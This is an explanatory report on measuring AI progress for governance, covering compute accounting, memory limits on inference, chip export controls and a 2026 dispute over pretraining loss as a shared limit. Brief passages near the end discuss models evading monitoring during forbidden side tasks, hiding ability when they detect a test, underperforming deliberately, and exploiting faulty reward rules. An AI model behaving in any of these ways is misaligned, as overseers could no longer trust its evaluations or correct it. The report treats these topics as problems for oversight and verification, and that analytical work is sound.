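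A threshold based on research spending would cover a well-funded start-up earlier. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has criteria that include $500 million in annual spending on AI research and development, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It combines these with a separate test of what the company's systems can do. Company-based rules need such a test to exclude large businesses whose AI poses little danger. A company could still avoid a spending threshold by describing research as product development or by buying a finished model.

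A company's use of compute is closer to what drives progress than a single model's compute total is. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work in chip-hours and limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The log would include compute used for failed experiments, synthetic data and reward models, much of which is missing from a single model's total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its figures.

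The main difficulty is deciding what each job is for. The same reinforcement learning run might make a model both safer and better at research, and a company under a limit would have reason to label it as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. Their method would still not identify dangerous models, because a company could produce one in a single efficient training run while staying within its limit.

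## 2026: Chips and memory for running models as the limit

Chip-hours and FLOP totals are poor measures of how many users a company can serve, because the speed at which a chip generates text often depends on how fast it can read its memory. This limitation matters more as use grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them is growing 3.4-fold.

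### Why generating text depends on memory

To generate a token, a chip has to read from memory all the weights (trained parameters) that the token uses. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 4 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 25 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. At one byte per weight, 100 gigabytes hold 100 billion weights, and a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second finishes that in 0.1 milliseconds, so it spends more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory. Doubling its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data, would raise the user's speed from 40 tokens a second to 80, while doubling its arithmetic speed would leave it at 40.

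When the chip reads a prompt, by contrast, it already has all the tokens, so it can process thousands of them each time it reads the weights. For an 8,000-token prompt, the same chip needs at least 0.8 seconds for the arithmetic but can read the weights in 25 milliseconds. Engineers call this stage prefill and call the generation of new tokens decoding. During prefill, the chip also stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it reads each time it generates a new token.

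### Sharing each read among many users

Providers make decoding cheaper by batching, or generating the next token for many users at once. In the example, 250 users could share each 25-millisecond read of the model's weights before the arithmetic took as long as the read. But the chip also has to read a separate cache for each user.

Epoch AI worked through the realistic case of running Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. Each token uses only some of the weights, but different users' tokens use different weights, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. For a batch of B users with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, reading memory during decoding takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. The table shows what this implies if memory is the only limit.

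| Users on the rack | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 seconds | 56,000 | 1,120 |
| 200 | 0.97 seconds | 207,000 | 1,030 |
| 870 | 1.30 seconds | 668,000 | 770 |

During decoding, the rack can use its idle arithmetic capacity to process the next users' prompts. At around 870 users none is left, and more users only slow everyone down. Real systems run well below these speeds. When Epoch AI calibrated its model on 111 test runs, chips achieved 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated bandwidth, which cut its estimate for the rack by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second.

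Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates the overall gain at 1.6- to 2-fold. The method stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

Batching makes a single speed figure for a chip hard to interpret. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the total was 804. Nexithon prefers goodput, the number of requests per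 second that meet every speed target. Goodput can fall while total output is still rising, because a system that accepts too many requests finishes most of them late.

### Long contexts and stored work

Longer prompts make arithmetic the limit at smaller batch sizes, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI calculates that the useful batch falls from about 870 users to 130 when prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens.

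That holds if the system processes every prompt from the beginning. An AI agent working on a long task sends mostly the same text with each new request, so a provider that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. Memory then becomes the limit again. According to Epoch AI, the cache for a 128,000-token context takes about 4.2 gigabytes, so the caches of 120 such users take as long to read as all of Kimi K2.6's weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that long agent sessions overfill the fast memory next to the chip, which forces providers to move caches to slower storage.

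In a test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight Nvidia B300 chips for eight hours. When the system could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60 percent of its prefill work repeated calculations it had already done. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so the comparison may favor its product, but extra storage can clearly replace a lot of arithmetic.

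### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a measure that takes these effects into account. It compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to Nexithon Technologies, the index fixes a workload, estimates how much of it each chip can handle, and expresses the result as a multiple of Nvidia's GB300.

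A GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, but has about 25 times its capacity on the agentic workloads in the index. A company with 100,000 H100s therefore has the equivalent of 40,000 GB300s by arithmetic speed and 4,000 by the index.

No single specification improved 25-fold, but smaller improvements can compound. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model leaves 140 for users' caches. Eight B300s, which use the same generation of silicon as the GB300, have 2,304 gigabytes, so the same model leaves 1,804, about 13 times as much. Connections between chips also affect capacity, and the index gives a GB300 in a group of 72 chips about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight.

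The 25-fold figure is an estimate for one type of work. The H100 would probably compare much better when running a small model on short questions, because it would have memory to spare.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales and found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A changing mix of chips could explain such a gap. Suppose the world had only H100s and GB300s, and the GB300s' share of total FLOP per second rose from 30 to 60 percent. An H100 has a tenth of a GB300's inference capacity per FLOP, so average capacity per FLOP would rise from 0.37 to 0.64 of the GB300's level. That is a 1.7-fold increase, close to the actual ratio of 4.6 to 2.6, which is almost 1.8.

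### Supply against demand

Even supply growth of 4.6-fold a year is much slower than the growth in demand that Epoch AI estimates. If both rates continued, demand would double relative to supply every year.

That would not mean an immediate shortage, because existing chips appear to have spare capacity for short requests. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for long contexts. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. If it generates one token for every eight it reads, its output is about 130 million tokens a second.

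If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. That could exceed the supply at long context lengths. Anthropic has already cut usage quotas at peak hours.

The estimate of demand growth is the weakest part of this comparison. It comes from total tokens at Google and across the industry, which mix large models with small ones. Some of the growth happened because tokens became cheaper. As a fixed level of capability gets cheaper, users can move routine work to smaller models, so a shortage would mostly raise the price of the best models rather than leave people without AI.

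### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Chipmakers cannot quickly meet this demand, because an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, as well as a processor and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC's version of this packaging is called CoWoS.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor wafers. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production. AI companies could get more processor wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, who use most of the rest, but they couldn't get much more HBM this way because they already used nearly all of it.

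AI companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS supply does not by itself prove a shortage. These products have few other uses, so AI companies would buy most of the supply even if factories had spare capacity. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Annual spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion over the same period. These increases are consistent with a tightening supply of memory, but designers were also putting more memory on each chip.

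CoWoS capacity has grown quickly, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, so total supply is limited but not fixed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

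| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving users and research in 2025. Research, mostly experiments, had taken the larger share in 2024.

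Final training runs look small next to fleets of this size. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 870,000 H100 equivalents. At 30 percent of full speed, they could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about three weeks.

AI companies' chip fleets have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

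### Inference capacity or total compute

An AI lab can move most of its chips between research and serving users, so a shortage in one soon becomes a shortage in the other. If serving a popular model takes more chips, researchers run fewer experiments. This suggests that the binding constraint is total compute, and that serving users is one of several demands on it.

Growth in use has not yet forced OpenAI to shrink its research. At the end of 2025, an equal split of its computing power between research and serving users would have left research with more than twice the company's entire fleet of a year earlier, which was about 386,000 H100 equivalents. But researchers might have had more if fewer people had used ChatGPT.

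However, chips are not perfectly interchangeable. By the index, moving one GB300 from serving agents to pretraining removes as much inference capacity as moving 25 H100s, but the 25 H100s add ten times as much arithmetic capacity to pretraining. A laboratory with both should keep the GB300s for generating text and pretrain on the H100s where it can. It may then have enough arithmetic capacity but too little fast memory.

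Reinforcement learning also needs fast memory, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, at 2N FLOP per token compared with 6N for training. But if memory limits generation to less than a third of the arithmetic speed the chips reach in training, generation takes more than half the time. A shortage of memory can therefore slow the training of reasoning models as well as their use.

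A company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's chip supply if the company takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its computing power grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### The H20 and the H100

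Export controls based on processing speed are a poor fit for this kind of shortage. The 2022 controls limited both processing speed and interconnect, but the October 2023 revision dropped the interconnect limit. Under the revision, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some lower-scoring chips, depending on their performance per square millimetre. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under these limits.

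| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Export-control score | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and 19 percent more bandwidth. With a model that has 50 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token, a single user could get at most 67 tokens a second from an H100 and 80 from an H20.

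The difference can be larger with long contexts. Suppose each user's cache takes 1 gigabyte, which holds about 30,000 tokens at Kimi K2.6's rate. The H100 has room for 30 users and takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so it generates about 1,260 tokens a second across all users. The H20 has room for 46 users and reads its full memory in the same time, so it generates about 1,920 tokens a second.

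The H20 is worse than the H100 at tasks limited by arithmetic speed. It would take at least 2.7 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt, compared with 0.4 for the H100. With short contexts and hundreds of users, the H100 could generate several times as many tokens. The H20 is also a poor chip for pretraining. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training and some kinds of inference, but it still let China buy a very good chip for generating long answers. Soon afterwards, reasoning models made generating long answers the more valuable use.

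### From arithmetic to memory in US controls

US officials have since added memory to the controls in three steps. In December 2024, the Commerce Department restricted exports of HBM to China, setting a limit on bandwidth per square millimetre that covered every type then in production. The restriction applied only to memory sold separately. Memory packaged with a processor came under the rules for the finished chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM.

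In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. That July the government said it would grant licences.

A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China set limits on both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department would consider exports case by case if a chip's performance score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, met both limits. Sellers also had to meet several conditions, including keeping shipments to China to no more than half the volume sold in the United States. More powerful chips, such as the GB300, still faced a presumption of denial.

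The January formula better describes what a chip can do for inference but is much more permissive. An H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than an H20 and more than six times its arithmetic speed. The formula also scores chips individually, although the index shows that grouping them differently can nearly double their capacity.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is well suited to being a point of control because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and each stack is a physical object with a measurable speed. But a rule that covered only HBM would miss chips that don't use it, such as Groq's inference chips, which keep their data in memory on the processor itself and can move 150 terabytes a second. Each of these chips holds very little data, so a large model has to be spread across many of them.

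### China's capacity to run models

China has much less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage at around tenfold. It also quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

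The gap between individual sites is similar. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

The gap in inference could be narrower than these figures suggest, because H20s add more to China's ability to generate text than their arithmetic speed implies. It could also be wider, because American companies own most of the GB300s, which by the index are worth ten times as much per FLOP as H100s for agentic work.

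Huawei is designing chips for both stages of inference. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip with memory of its own design. One, for prefill, reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, and the other, for decoding and training, reads it at 4 terabytes a second, the same as the H20. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Flash is DeepSeek's smaller line, and small models are easier to serve on chips with limited memory. The American restriction on HBM sales to China will matter less each year if Huawei can make enough of its own. Otherwise, memory may hold back Chinese AI more than processors do.

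## Late 2026: The dispute over pretraining loss as a shared measure

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about what to measure if training compute no longer tracks capability. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base common limits on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text before any later training. He also published OpenAI's figures, which laboratories rarely disclose. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and replied that a limit on loss alone would stop the wrong models.

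### Prediction as a guide to progress

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing one process, which is training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a huge body of text. Prediction allows compression because a program can give short codes to the tokens a model expects and long codes to the others. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. At OpenAI's loss for GPT-3.5, about 0.99, the average token of its test text would take 1.43 bits. At 0.76, the loss of a recent model, it would take 1.10 bits, making the compressed text 23 percent smaller. Because the model has never seen the test text, it can predict it well only if it has learned patterns that also hold for other text.

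OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team already preferred loss to task benchmarks as its core measure, according to Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 on, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. This test stayed usable as benchmarks saturated during those years.

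KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chains of thought |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

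Earlier research supports the idea that abilities appear at particular losses. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss did equally well on tests, even when they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But these models shared one body of training data and one tokenizer, while OpenAI's models since 2022 have not. The finding also doesn't help predict which ability will appear next. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them.

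### How common limits would work

Developers would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements. None would cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

Pachocki's urgency comes from progress in mathematics. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027 and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve as quickly.

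### What OpenAI's curve shows

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold speed-up. At the newer rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. This forecast is fragile because the steep line covers less than a year of models.

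Most of the earlier decline in loss happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. On this evidence, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The sudden drop in 2026 may simply reflect a backlog of improvements at OpenAI. A LessWrong user points out in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

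The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so each token is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 with the old one, a clear improvement on GPT-4. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

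Capability indices did not change pace when OpenAI's loss did. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall sharply in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On 5 December, three METR researchers offered the hypothesis that OpenAI's models may have relied on lower loss and better use of extra output tokens in different proportions over time. Better use of extra tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves.

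### Efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses

Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but one's methods are ten times as efficient. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the efficient developer's model has about a third less reducible loss, the same as if it had used 10²⁶ FLOP with the other developer's methods. A limit on loss would therefore apply to the better model without requiring an estimate of its developer's efficiency. This is an advantage when most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers loss a much better basis than compute for this reason.

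Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how large such gains can be. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, and a FLOP count would miss all of it.

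However, Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss because the models had trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. A model that has seen more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else, so part of the fall in OpenAI's loss could reflect a change in its training mix. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training FLOP. That would help distinguish gains due to compute from gains due to better methods, which the plot against release dates cannot do.

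### Kaplan's test case

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out RL. He combined OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists by model. The last column shows whether each model would break a hypothetical limit by having a loss below 0.90.

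| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | With a limit at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* equated 5 points at launch with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If Anthropic's scale has similar spacing, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a time horizon about 20 times longer, with almost no change in loss.

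Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The similar losses also make it more likely that the three share a base model, as Ord assumed when he separated RL's gains from those of longer answers.

Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's scores because its index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* warns that few results connect the internal and public data, so the two scales are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's public index still ranks the reasoning models in the same order, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

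The test case is less damaging to a loss limit meant to restrain what a developer could build next. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging loss, since neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and if reasoning training had added as much to GPT-4.5, the result would have scored 159. The gain might have been different, but a limit at 0.90 would have kept OpenAI from the stronger starting point. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's own summary, that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities" and no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a model with a high loss may also need examining.

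### Gaming the number and shifting to RL

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Changes to the training set-up or the test format can raise the loss without weakening the model. For example, a developer could leave most of its code out of pretraining, record a poor loss on the code test, and add the code in a later stage. Developers have the opposite incentive with benchmarks, where they want high scores. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter developers from inflating their loss. A developer also needs accurate loss figures for its own research, so an evaluator with access to internal records could look for a second set of figures.

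Kaplan's third objection is that barring developers from improving pretraining could push them to put more effort into RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a faulty scoring rule may carry the habit into other work. This risk is plausible, but the reported evidence concerns flaws in particular environments and does not show that a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes from RL than from pretraining.

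*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a pause in pretraining also leaves developers free to look for better methods. When the limit rises, they could apply at once everything they have found. If gw's explanation of the Spud model is right, OpenAI has already had a jump of this kind, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining for reasons other than a limit.

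### Losses on different code

Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.90 at OpenAI cannot be compared with a loss of 0.90 at Anthropic. Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two laboratories' loss curves. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss was still declining steadily before then.

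Laboratories could each set a limit in their own units, but equal reductions in loss may not represent equal progress. Nobody knows how low loss can go on a given body of code, which Pachocki acknowledges is a weakness of the measure. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the reducible loss and take about 47 times as much effective compute under the Chinchilla formula. If the lowest possible loss were 0.30, the same step would take only about three times as much.

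An outside evaluator could remove much of the problem by testing every laboratory's base models on the same collection of text. The evaluator would need to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, so that different tokenizers did not affect the result. It would also have to keep the collection secret, because a laboratory that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Models trained on more text similar to the collection would still have an advantage, so the collection should cover many subjects and languages.

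Mowshowitz wants Google and others to publish their pretraining losses even before the figures are comparable, because he thinks the trend within one family of models is already useful. The best case for loss is as an early warning. A developer can forecast it before a training run and measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before RL has made the model into a capable agent. Every other measure in the dispute requires a finished model. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss, not about whether to use several measures.

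### Capability and evasion of monitoring

Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

An index such as ECI would fill the largest gap, because it includes the effects of RL and longer answers. But it works better for following trends than for setting a fixed limit. New benchmarks can change the scores of existing models, so a rule that stopped models at 170 points would need a frozen version of the index, and the benchmarks in that version would eventually saturate. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model that could automate AI research but did poorly at everything else might stay below the limit.

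Testing whether a model can evade monitoring is closer to the purpose of the limits, since both Pachocki and Kaplan want to know whether people can still oversee the models. An evaluator might have a model attempt a forbidden side task under the developer's monitoring system and count how often the system detects it. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a developer could pass by improving either. A low rate of evasion is hard to interpret because a model that detects the test may not show its full ability.

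### How much research Claude leads

The third measure comes closest to measuring what both men fear, AI improving itself faster than people can oversee it. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

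A share of the work is different from a speed-up. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work at no cost in human time and nothing else changed, the staff could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, as much. Claude can also save people time on work that it does not lead, as Anthropic's earlier figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggest:

- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.
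- In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.
- In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The March poll came only a month after Claude's share of research leadership was below 1 percent. The leadership figure may therefore lag behind acceleration but better reflect how much of the direction of research people have handed over. None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. Researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

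Anthropic also tested research judgment, the skill for which human records are scarce. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to propose the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. The rise between models is more informative than either score, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly and another Claude model judged the answers.

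Kaplan links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A laboratory that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An outsider could check compliance from usage records, without estimating how much the model would have accelerated the work.

### Who could check the figures

OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's proposal includes independent testers and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The access they need depends on the measure being used.

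| Measure | Who could verify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | An evaluator who can run the base model on secret text | Confirming that this is the model the developer went on to use |
| Overall capability | Anyone with access to a released model, but only embedded evaluators for internal ones | Deliberate underperformance and unequal test budgets |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Evaluators with access to both the model and the monitoring system | Telling inability from concealment |
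| AI's role in research | Embedded evaluators who can see work records and interview staff | Agreeing on what counts as leading the work |

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In an early trial of such access, METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

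The published evidence was ambiguous too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores using different selections of models. METR had argued that a one-time jump could not fully explain the recent gains. dprkay found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. The two accounts imply different things about how much Claude is speeding up its own development, and readers would need the redacted evidence to choose between them.

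Loss is easier to disclose than most of this evidence. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but they cannot learn from a list of losses how to train a better model.
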